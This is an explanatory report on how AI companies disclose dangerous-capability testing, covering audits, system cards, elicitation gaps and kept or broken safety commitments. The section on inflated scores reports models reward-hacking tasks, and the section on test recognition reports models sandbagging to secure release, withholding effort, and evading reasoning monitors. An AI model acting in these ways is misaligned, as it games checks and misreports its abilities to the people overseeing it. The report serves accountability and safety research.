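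Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it was improving but not whether it had reached expert level. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that Gemini did better than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. On the virology test, the experts had taken a harder format than Gemini.

Reed and colleagues deliberately chose companies that already disclosed a great deal, so their results probably make the industry look more open than it is. They left out expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, and studies with human participants. All three researchers had helped write the checklist, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could grade the reports differently.

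*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger audit, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported comparable scores, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

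Most of these benchmarks have little to do with weapons or hacking, and because the audit collected its data automatically, it may have missed details that a company gives only in prose. It is relevant here mainly because it found that readers can rarely compare a developer's score with anyone else's, and often find a discrepancy when they can.

Benchmarks are also an indirect way to find out whether a model would help an attacker. An uplift trial tests this more directly by giving people a dangerous task and comparing those who have the model with those who do not. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), an indicator in its July 2025 AI Safety Index, found that only one of seven companies, Anthropic, had reported such a trial. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet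 resources, while the other group also had Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. A trial with groups this small can reliably detect only a large effect.

### Conclusions that companies did not explain

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman complained in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish many scores without explaining why those scores show that their models are safe.

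OpenAI, for example, placed its models "on the cusp" of its High threshold for biological threats. It reported four biology tests of o3. The model matched or beat human experts on three, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI thought the test was nearing the limit of its usefulness. Stein-Perlman thought these results seemed to suggest that o3 had dangerous abilities, and certainly did not rule them out. OpenAI may have had good reasons for its conclusion, but it did not give them.

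Anthropic often relied on comparisons between models. It repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4 when concluding that Sonnet did not need the strong safeguards it had put on Opus. But a model that is less capable than a dangerous one may still be dangerous itself. For one group of hacking tests, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 had generally done better than an earlier model on all three simulated networks. The earlier model had already passed two of the three, so Opus 4's results must have been high, but Anthropic still concluded that it had ruled out dangerous hacking ability.

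Stein-Perlman did accept that Google's hacking scores were low enough to suggest that its model was safe, although Google had not stated what score would have worried it. His essay is one critic's reading and has no scoring system, but its central point matches the finding by Reed and colleagues that no company had stated clearly what evidence would change its mind.

Companies have a partial defence because the science of these tests is young, and a company that promised to follow a fixed cutoff might have to act on a number it no longer believed. Reed and colleagues accept this argument but think a company could still publish, before testing, a list of the kinds of results that would raise its estimate of the risk, and revise the list if it learned something new.

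### Following one claim about Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, shows how much reporting has changed since then. Anthropic treats the model as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons (the CB-1 threshold), but not novel ones (CB-2).

Anthropic has written that it is hard to be fully confident whether its other recent models cross CB-1, so it assumes as a precaution that they do. If that assumption is wrong, the company will have applied safeguards that the models did not need.

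If Anthropic wrongly judged Opus 5.5 to be below the CB-2 threshold, the model could have too little protection. To cross this threshold, a model must let a well-funded team develop and use a novel weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist. In the summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reasons that the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Readers therefore need to know how Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to understand the claim.

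Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 contains the kind of explanation that Stein-Perlman had found missing. Experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biology experts' median rating was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts thought it helped about as much as a knowledgeable specialist would, and a third gave it 0. No expert has given any model a 4 in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic also described the model's faults, which included few original ideas, guesses presented as real figures, and tenfold errors of scale.

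One exercise suggests the opposite. Five biologists with PhDs, each working with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best non-specialist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that non-specialists using the model had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

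This result matters because CB-2 is about replacing scarce expertise. It makes Anthropic's conclusion that the model fell below CB-2 look less secure than the expert ratings suggest. It does not show that Mythos 5.1 crossed the threshold, since there were only five teams, the task was defensive, and the specialists were not necessarily among the best in the world. Anthropic also acknowledged that some of the model's faults may have been more pronounced in the version the experts used, which had no safeguards. The faults that kept the model below CB-2 may therefore be partly due to the choice of test version.

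The earlier judgments in this series were not clear-cut either. In the *Claude Fable 5* system card (June 2026), Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model equalled or slightly beat Mythos 5 on automated chemical and biological tests. Anthropic still placed Opus 5 below CB-2, citing other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in this area. Mythos 5.1 then showed modest gains over both models, and Opus 5.5 differed modestly from Mythos 5.1.

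A series of small gains can add up to a large one, and this series began with a model that Anthropic found hard to judge. The biology experts who had tested both Mythos models rated the newer one no more helpful than the older one, which is somewhat reassuring. But a comparison with an earlier model is weak evidence that a new model is below a threshold, unless the earlier one was well below it.

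Anthropic had also reworded the CB-2 threshold, describing the change as a clarification. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a public tracker of company policies, records that the threshold previously concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the 2026 version, a model meets it only if it can replace world-leading expertise. A model that gives well-resourced attackers significant help, as Anthropic believed Mythos 5 could, might therefore meet the older description but not the newer one.

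Readers can thus see the threshold, the rating scale, the experts' scores and the model's main faults, but not the conversations behind those scores, which there are good reasons not to publish. Publishing a cutoff for the ratings would not help an attacker, but the scale has none, so readers do not know whether Anthropic would have changed its mind if, say, two experts had given the model a 4.

Outside tests of Opus 5.5 filled only part of the gap. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days but tested its effect on AI research rather than on weapons. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists another outside tester, Frontier Design, which had organised the crop-disease exercise with Mythos 5.1.

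Anthropic's reporting policy may leave outsiders with less evidence about future models. According to its card for Opus 5, Anthropic may skip expensive work such as uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, and may discuss a threshold in less detail once the matching safeguards are in place. This is a sensible use of testers' time, but the public may learn less about a danger after a model becomes capable enough to need safeguards against it.

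System cards also describe a model's safeguards only around the time of its release. For *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), SecureBio repeatedly sent Opus 5.5 the same set of biology questions. Between October 29 and November 5, the share of harmless or near-harmless questions it answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while it continued to refuse about 99% of the hazardous ones. The change made the model more useful without an obvious loss of safety, but it meant that the September system card was out of date within weeks.

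### Redactions and admissions in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports explain its reasoning at greater length than the system cards do. The public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is redacted. It has a section on the scope of redactions and transparency, and another on changes to how the reports are governed and reviewed.

In a related report in February, Anthropic gave two reasons for removing text, the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity, which are much the same as those the Seoul commitments allow. Most people would accept the risk of misuse as a reason to withhold details of a weapons test. Commercial sensitivity is harder to accept without an outside check, because the company is weighing its own commercial interest against the public's interest.

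Anthropic has let METR see some text that it withheld from the public. It gave METR all the redacted text in its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR saw five passages that the public could not when it reviewed that section of the February 2026 risk report. Anthropic also removed an entire appendix, including its title, from the February 2026 report.

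A marked redaction is better than the silent omissions in Dye's model, because readers at least know that something is missing. But they cannot tell whether the missing passage is bad news, a trade secret or something useful to an attacker, so they can infer little from the redaction unless someone they trust has read the original.

The unredacted parts of the August report contain much that Anthropic might have preferred to keep quiet. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlighted the admission that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not cover contractors' conversations for eleven months after the company first released models with them in May 2025. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low".

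The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind after reading Anthropic's. He thought the company had revealed alarming facts it did not have to disclose. He would have expected it to make mistakes at least as bad, but not to admit to all of them. He said his favourable view assumed that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst.

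The filter episode justifies both the praise and the doubt. Few companies would voluntarily disclose such a failure, but Anthropic did so on August 14, about four months after the gap had closed. Someone testing the public product could not have found the gap, because it affected only contractors.

### Why the reports have grown

Company reports are now much longer than the ones Bowen and colleagues read. In late 2025, Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.5* contrasted Google's brief overview of its tests on Gemini 3 Pro with Anthropic's 150 pages on Opus 4.5, and complained that both companies mentioned tests whose results they withheld. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 runs to 217 pages, and Anthropic's August risk report to 186. OpenAI even published a system card for an update to ChatGPT's existing models. In that card, *GPT-5.6 August update*, OpenAI treats the models as High capability in both hacking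 and biology.

Length is an imperfect sign of a report's quality. Anthropic's card for Opus 5, for example, has about 12 pages on chemical and biological tests and more than 40 on general abilities such as coding and mathematics. The best evidence of a company's candour is its disclosure of unflattering results. In the card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model it evaluated in one set of tests, which were run without the released product's extra safeguards.

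It is hard to tell whether voluntary norms or new laws caused these improvements. Anthropic tests its models under its own safety framework and under a separate document that sets out how it complies with California and EU law. In July 2026 it defined CB-1 and CB-2 as thresholds in its own framework. By the time it released Mythos 5.1, it was describing them as part of both documents. Because Anthropic now uses the same tests to meet its voluntary commitments and its legal obligations, outsiders cannot tell what it would publish without the law.

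The order of events doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI published results for o1 with and without safeguards in 2024, before either legal regime applied, which suggests that norms can work without a law. But companies could see regulation coming, and a draft of the EU's code of practice already called for this comparison when Bowen and colleagues were writing in early 2025. Regulators may have drawn on the best company reports while companies prepared for regulation.

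More capable models also give companies more to test and explain, and a detailed report may impress customers. A fair comparison would need similar developers that face no legal duties, but the leading American companies do business in California and Europe, which both impose such duties.

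## How far reported test scores can understate what a model can do

Even a long and candid report can contain a misleading score. A model that solves a task without cheating clearly has the ability to do it, but a failure may only reflect weak elicitation, such as a poor prompt or too few tries. A score is therefore usually a minimum, and how far it falls below the model's actual ability depends on the testers' effort.

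### One hacking test, two methods

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that include finding and exploiting flaws in small programs. Every model did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that such models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the method was unrealistically difficult. Meta gave the model a program's source code and asked for a single input that would break it, without letting the model write out any reasoning. A human researcher would try something, see what happened and try again.

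Glazunov and Brand let the models work in a similar way, with room to reason, a tool for looking up parts of the code, Python for calculations, a debugger for watching the program run, and an automatic check on whether the attack had worked. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. The table gives their results on one group of tests, where 1.00 is a perfect score. In Meta's paper, GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 on these tests.

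| Model | Meta's method, 1 attempt | Meta's method, 20 attempts | With tools, 1 attempt | With tools, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.96 |

Most of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement came from the new working conditions, since 20 attempts under Meta's method raised its score only to 0.20. The same conditions barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, because a weaker model struggles to use several tools in sequence. Under Meta's method the two models look equally harmless. A poor test can therefore understate abilities most in the models that deserve the most attention.

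Prompt wording also affected scores. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling Gemini 1.5 Flash to find a vulnerability and exploit it, its score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

Even so, GPT-4 Turbo was not dangerously good at hacking. Glazunov and Brand thought models still had to improve substantially before they would make a difference to security researchers' daily work. One of their reasons was that each test program was small and certain to contain a flaw. AI Lab Watch agrees that the model was not dangerous, but points out that Meta's test could not have shown this.

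### Ten tries instead of one

Suppose a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success in ten tries is about 65%. With 20 tries it is about 88%. A company that ran the test once per task would report about 10%.

Scores usually rise more slowly with repeated attempts than they would if a model had the same chance of solving every problem, because it fails some problems every time. On a harder group of tests in CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo with tools solved 36% of problems in one attempt. If it had had a 36% chance on every problem, it would have solved about 99% of them within ten attempts, but it solved 69%.

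Readers cannot work out a model's ten-attempt score from its one-attempt score, because models with the same average can differ in how often they solve each task. Two models might both average 50% on a single attempt, one by always solving the same half of the tasks and the other by solving each task half the time. Given ten attempts at each task, the first would still solve 50% of them and the second would solve about 99.9%. Telling the two apart requires the results for each task, which only the company has.

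The more relevant score depends on the danger. A hacker can run an attack on a test machine and see at once whether it worked, so nine failures are only a small setback. Someone trying to grow a virus might spend weeks on each attempt and never learn which step went wrong. Scores that allow repeated attempts are therefore a better guide to hacking, and to AI research that a computer can check, than to most laboratory work.

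Google DeepMind scored its only test of AI research on one attempt per task and reported about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because it expected that developers could easily improve on a 10% success rate. But by mid-2025, according to AI Lab Watch, both Anthropic and OpenAI were giving their models only one attempt at each AI research task.

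### Different testers and extra training

Different testers can get very different scores from the same model. RE-Bench is METR's set of AI research tasks, on which a score of 1 corresponds very roughly to a human expert. On some of these tasks, Anthropic measured 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the older Sonnet 3.6. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models, though Anthropic cautioned that its figures were not directly comparable with METR's.

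These three re-tests date from 2024 and 2025, and companies have since replaced the models involved. Zach Stein-Perlman, who collected them for AI Lab Watch, called them cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. The re-tests show that large gaps can occur, but not how common they are. In a more reassuring comparison from 2026, SecureBio's virology score for OpenAI's Astra was only about two percentage points above OpenAI's own. But differences in tools and persistence probably affect scores less on a fixed set of questions than on a hacking or research task.

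Testers can also train a model further, either to stop it refusing or to give it practice at the kind of task in the test. Anyone who steals a model or downloads an open one can do the same. Barnett and Thiergart think a company may be able to justify confidence in its assessment of misuse risk if its testers have advantages that attackers lack. The testers would have a version without refusal training and could train it further, while the public would have only monitored access. Most of that advantage disappears if someone steals the model.

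Test results are harder to trust when the concern is that a model might cause harm on its own. Testers then have no human attacker to outdo, so they must get close to the limit of the model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to show that testers have reached that limit. Anthropic similarly conceded in its 2025 pilot risk report that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of sabotage capabilities.

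Safeguards can also lower a score. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came from the same training, but Fable 5 has filters that detect hacking requests and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed much like Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, while Mythos 5 scored far higher on tasks such as developing exploits. Companies usually avoid this error by testing without the released product's safeguards, which Anthropic describes as standard practice for hacking tests in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

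### Inflated scores and tests that are too easy

A score shows the minimum a model can do only if the model earned it fairly. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes two ways the model cheated on AI research tasks. When asked to make code run faster, it moved the work into a part of the program that the timer did not measure. In a forecasting task, it found the data the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic checks its test transcripts for such problems, but a reader who sees only the scores cannot.

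Glazunov and Brand found that some of Meta's harder problems had an unintended easy solution. When they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score with tools and 20 attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

A test can also become too easy. Once two models both score close to 100%, it cannot measure how much better the newer one is. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had mostly reached the top of its existing hacking benchmarks, and turned to new tasks involving real software. The August 2026 risk report had a similar problem. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities."

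### When a model recognises the test

The gap can come from the model as well as from the testers' choices, if the model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that leading models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond strategically. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a model that named the testing organisations Apollo Research and METR in its reasoning and underperformed so that its developer would still release it. One likely cause of evaluation awareness is that companies train models on tests, which teaches the models what tests look like.

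Models' awareness of being tested appears to be increasing, though researchers measure it in different ways. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a summary of a talk by Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, gives rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models. Anthropic now uses tools that examine a model's internal workings to look for awareness that the model never puts into words. In audits of the models' behaviour, it found evidence in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5 transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice.

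These figures do not show how much the results would have changed if the model had believed the situation was real. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic hardly estimates the size or even the direction of this effect on Mythos 5.2. Other experiments suggest that the effect can be substantial. Hobbhahn reported that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed the models' awareness of being tested, and less when researchers strengthened it. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 to cheat for higher scores, and that version cheated much less when the task was presented as a test for cheating.

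Those experiments concern how models behave, and there is less evidence that models hide dangerous abilities. Anthropic's August risk report describes one episode that comes close. In an experiment, Anthropic asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misbehave. Claude improved existing methods but held back from inventing new ones, and Anthropic found out only three days later, when someone read through Claude's notebook. The task was not a capability test, and Claude's reluctance may have been reasonable, as Zvi suggests. But a grader who saw only the output could easily have concluded that Claude could not do the task.

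Anthropic concedes in the same report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarises Anthropic's reasons why a model might underperform on dangerous-capability tests. A person could instruct it to, or it could decide to by itself, perhaps to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic by basing them on real internal transcripts. It also wants evidence that does not depend on fooling the model, such as from monitoring models in actual use.

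Anthropic argues that a model's awareness of being tested only partly undermines its assessments of whether models have harmful tendencies. Much of its argument depends on the separate claim that its models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. It lists as a limitation that they may be better at this than it believes, and accepts that many of its other conclusions would then fail. Zvi thinks Anthropic understates the problem, because awareness would distort the results most if a model were dangerous. This objection is persuasive, since a harmless model has little reason to hide anything.

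Google also treats the problem as a capability to measure. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* has a tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness", which covers abilities that could help a model undermine human oversight. Google's safety report could not rule out that Gemini 4 was approaching this level. Gemini 4 was also much more aware of tests than earlier Gemini models, and the evidence on how much this affected the results was mixed.

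Google relies heavily on reading the model's written reasoning, and avoids training the model against its monitors so that the reasoning stays informative. But Gemini 4 can often get past this kind of monitoring when it has a reason to, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. Anthropic, which uses the same method, accidentally let the reasoning of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 influence their rewards in 2.7% of episodes in part of their training, which could teach a model to write reasoning that the grader rewards. Anthropic's alignment researchers also warn that a transcript with no mention of a test is weak evidence that the model did not notice it was being tested.

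### Why companies limit their effort

Thorough elicitation is expensive. Ten attempts use roughly ten times as much computing as one, and building good tools for a model takes skilled people's time. Stein-Perlman, who wants companies to do more elicitation, accepts that it costs more than explaining existing results.

Companies also want to compare models fairly. For this reason, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, which covers general abilities, compares only models without extra tools. Yet the card combines a score from one attempt at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with other mathematics scores that use the best of 32. Identical conditions are sensible for ranking models, but an attacker can use whatever tools work best. A company could publish a standard score for comparison and a second score from its strongest effort.

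Safety precautions can also limit testing. Google kept its models off the internet during some hacking tests for security reasons, although a real attacker would have access. After the containment failures of 2026, few people would want companies to drop that precaution just to get a higher score.

### What a publication rule would reveal

Meta published its low hacking scores voluntarily. A law that required companies to publish only their results would have given the public the same misleading scores, with official backing. It might also reward companies for putting less effort into each test.

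The episode is not an argument for leaving disclosure to companies either. Glazunov and Brand could correct Meta's result because Meta had also released the test and they could run it on models that were already available. Companies rarely release their most sensitive weapons tests, for good reason. Outsiders who cannot repeat a test have to judge it from the company's description of its method, which is incomplete in most company reports.

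A more useful rule would require developers to disclose their testing method along with the score. Readers would need to know which version of the model the company tested, what tools and extra training the model had, how many attempts it made at each task, and how the testers counted refusals and partial successes. Most of these details would not help an attacker. Barnett and Thiergart would also have outside experts review a developer's reasons for believing that it brought out the model's full ability. They think that without good reasons for that belief, nobody should draw conclusions about a model beyond the specific tests it took.

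Transcripts are the best evidence of whether a model failed for lack of ability, gave up early, refused or cheated. Transcripts from weapons tests are often too dangerous to publish, so someone outside the company would have to read them in confidence. Reading the company's report does not replace this. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that section of the August report. They called their review "relatively lightweight", and they could examine Anthropic's reasoning but not the test records behind it.

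## Whether companies keep their voluntary promises to report

Developers have promised many of the disclosures that readers need, in the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and their own safety frameworks. For most of the time since then, no law required them to keep these promises. Outsiders have checked whether they did by scoring many companies at once and by following up on individual releases.

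### Scores for many companies at once

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments, using what each had published by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company reported its safety evaluations. Two researchers answered every question separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%.

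The average for public reporting was higher, at 64%. Every company described what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned credit for reporting safety evaluations. Nvidia and IBM each scored 86% on public reporting without that credit. OpenAI earned it but scored 71%, because it lost points for not describing its model's limitations and appropriate uses. Economic theory would predict that companies report capabilities more readily than safety evaluations.

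A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it does not prove a broken promise. A company may protect its models well and have good reason to keep the details private. That reason is weaker for public reporting, because the companies had promised to publish. But the commitments covered only models that went beyond the existing frontier or, for later signatories, beyond the company's own best model, so some of the eleven companies without credit may never have released a model that the promise covered. Wang and colleagues also point out that nobody set up a way to monitor whether companies kept their promises.

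*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rates what companies promise in twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best commitment made by any of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%. The criteria are deliberately demanding, so a low score doesn't mean a company is acting in bad faith.

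Anthropic scored 77% on sharing evaluation results, and OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%. All three promised to publish at least some information about their tests. Google DeepMind scored 43%. Under its framework, it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses a material risk to public safety, but it does not promise to publish results. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Six other companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had published no framework at all.

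These ratings depend on how the raters interpret the wording. On a separate measure of public disclosure, xAI scored 75%, the same as Anthropic. Yet its *Risk Management Framework* (xAI, 2025) states only that the company "may publish" benchmark results and other information, a promise that is almost impossible to break.

### Late and missing reports in 2025

Wang and colleagues gave Google and OpenAI credit for reporting safety evaluations, but each company released a model in 2025 without a timely report. Google published its safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model's release, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card.

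One defence, according to Transformer, is that the White House text did not specifically require companies to publish a report alongside the model. Google may therefore not have broken its promise, but the defence does not help OpenAI, which published no system card for GPT-4.1. OpenAI would have to argue that the model was not powerful enough for the promise to apply. The commitments never defined "overall more powerful", so OpenAI could largely decide for itself whether the model qualified.

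In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The company published its first model card and a finished safety framework in August. In a February draft of the framework, xAI (2025) had promised an updated version within three months, but it took six.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* treats the missing Grok 4 report as a failure to follow xAI's framework. This charge is less certain because xAI published the finished framework after releasing Grok 4, and the earlier draft applied only to models not yet in development. xAI more clearly fell short of the public transparency it had promised at Seoul, because for several weeks the public had no account of how it had tested its most important model.

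### Google's Deep Think update

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models reason for longer before they answer. On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance".

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published any. Gallagher recounts the replies in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety tests and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

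A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. Google's launch announcement supports the inference by saying that the "upgraded core intelligence" behind Gemini 3.1 Pro had first appeared in Deep Think the week before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Gemini 3.1 Pro model advanced reasoning tasks* (2026). But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the new model as based on Gemini 3 Pro, so the spokesperson's first answer may have been literally true. It was still a poor reason for relying on old tests, since a model built on an older one can be much more capable.

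The card reports a full evaluation, focused on Deep Think mode, which found that the model reached none of Google's critical capability levels. Its average score on METR's AI research tasks rose from 1.04 to 1.27, a much smaller gain than on the puzzles. In hacking, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google allowed for the cost of the extra computing.

Outsiders had to wait a week for these results, and the card gives no dates for the tests, so they can't tell whether Google kept its promise to evaluate the update. Google broke the promise if it ran the tests after February 12. If it ran them earlier, it kept the promise and only published the results late, which its framework allowed.

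### A published breach at xAI

xAI set an unusually clear limit in the framework it published on August 20, 2025. It would deploy a model only if the model's dishonesty rate was below 50% on a test called MASK. MASK compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie, and counts how often the model contradicts its own apparent beliefs.

Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model, which xAI released anyway. xAI said the result did not raise serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The framework makes no exception for coding models. In the same card, xAI acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat, and said it had therefore run most of the tests it had run on Grok 4.

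A coda to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an AI Lab Watch essay, points out that xAI never directly acknowledged breaking its rule. The breach is still clear from xAI's own documents, and outsiders know about it only because the company published a score outside its limit.

It is less clear that the breach made anyone less safe. The essay argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, so a passing score would not have been very reassuring either. Whether a model passes could also depend on its settings. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for another xAI model, gives a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning on and 63% with it off. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company was using a modified version of MASK by April 2026, so newer scores may not be comparable with the original limit.

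### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High capability in hacking. The Midas Project complained that this rating also required safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put those safeguards in place. The group also alleged that OpenAI had broken California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

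OpenAI rejected both charges and said it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). In its view, the framework requires these safeguards only if a model combines High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Proxy tests and the judgment of its internal experts indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

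OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) supports much of the watchdog's account. In it, OpenAI concedes that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that High hacking ability was enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI also concedes that its monitoring of the model's internal use would not have been adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment. The monitoring did not run in real time, so it could not stop harm as it happened.

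Gallagher contrasts these concessions with the card's opening statement that OpenAI was activating the safeguards associated with a High rating. The contrast is a little unfair, because OpenAI had put extensive safeguards against misuse in place, including refusal training, conversation scanning and identity checks for some users. The dispute is only about the safeguards against the model itself.

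OpenAI's defence depends on the model's lack of long-range autonomy, and the evidence in the card is mixed. OpenAI had no robust test for this ability. The model's hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it produce new findings after tens of hours of work. This does not prove OpenAI wrong, because finding software flaws for hours differs from pursuing a hidden plan inside a company. But OpenAI was less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It treated the model as High in hacking because it could not rule that ability out, yet it went without the misalignment safeguards because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy.

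Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, thought the framework's wording was unambiguous. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the company explained it in the same document that announced the model, too late for anyone to object before the release. A similar argument followed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, when critics told Fortune (2026) that an internal OpenAI model appeared to have met the higher Critical threshold.

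### Changing a promise instead of breaking it

In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise that if a model reached certain capabilities, it would put specified safeguards in place or pause. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, the company withdrew its commitment to pause whether or not competitors did, so failing to pause would no longer break that promise.

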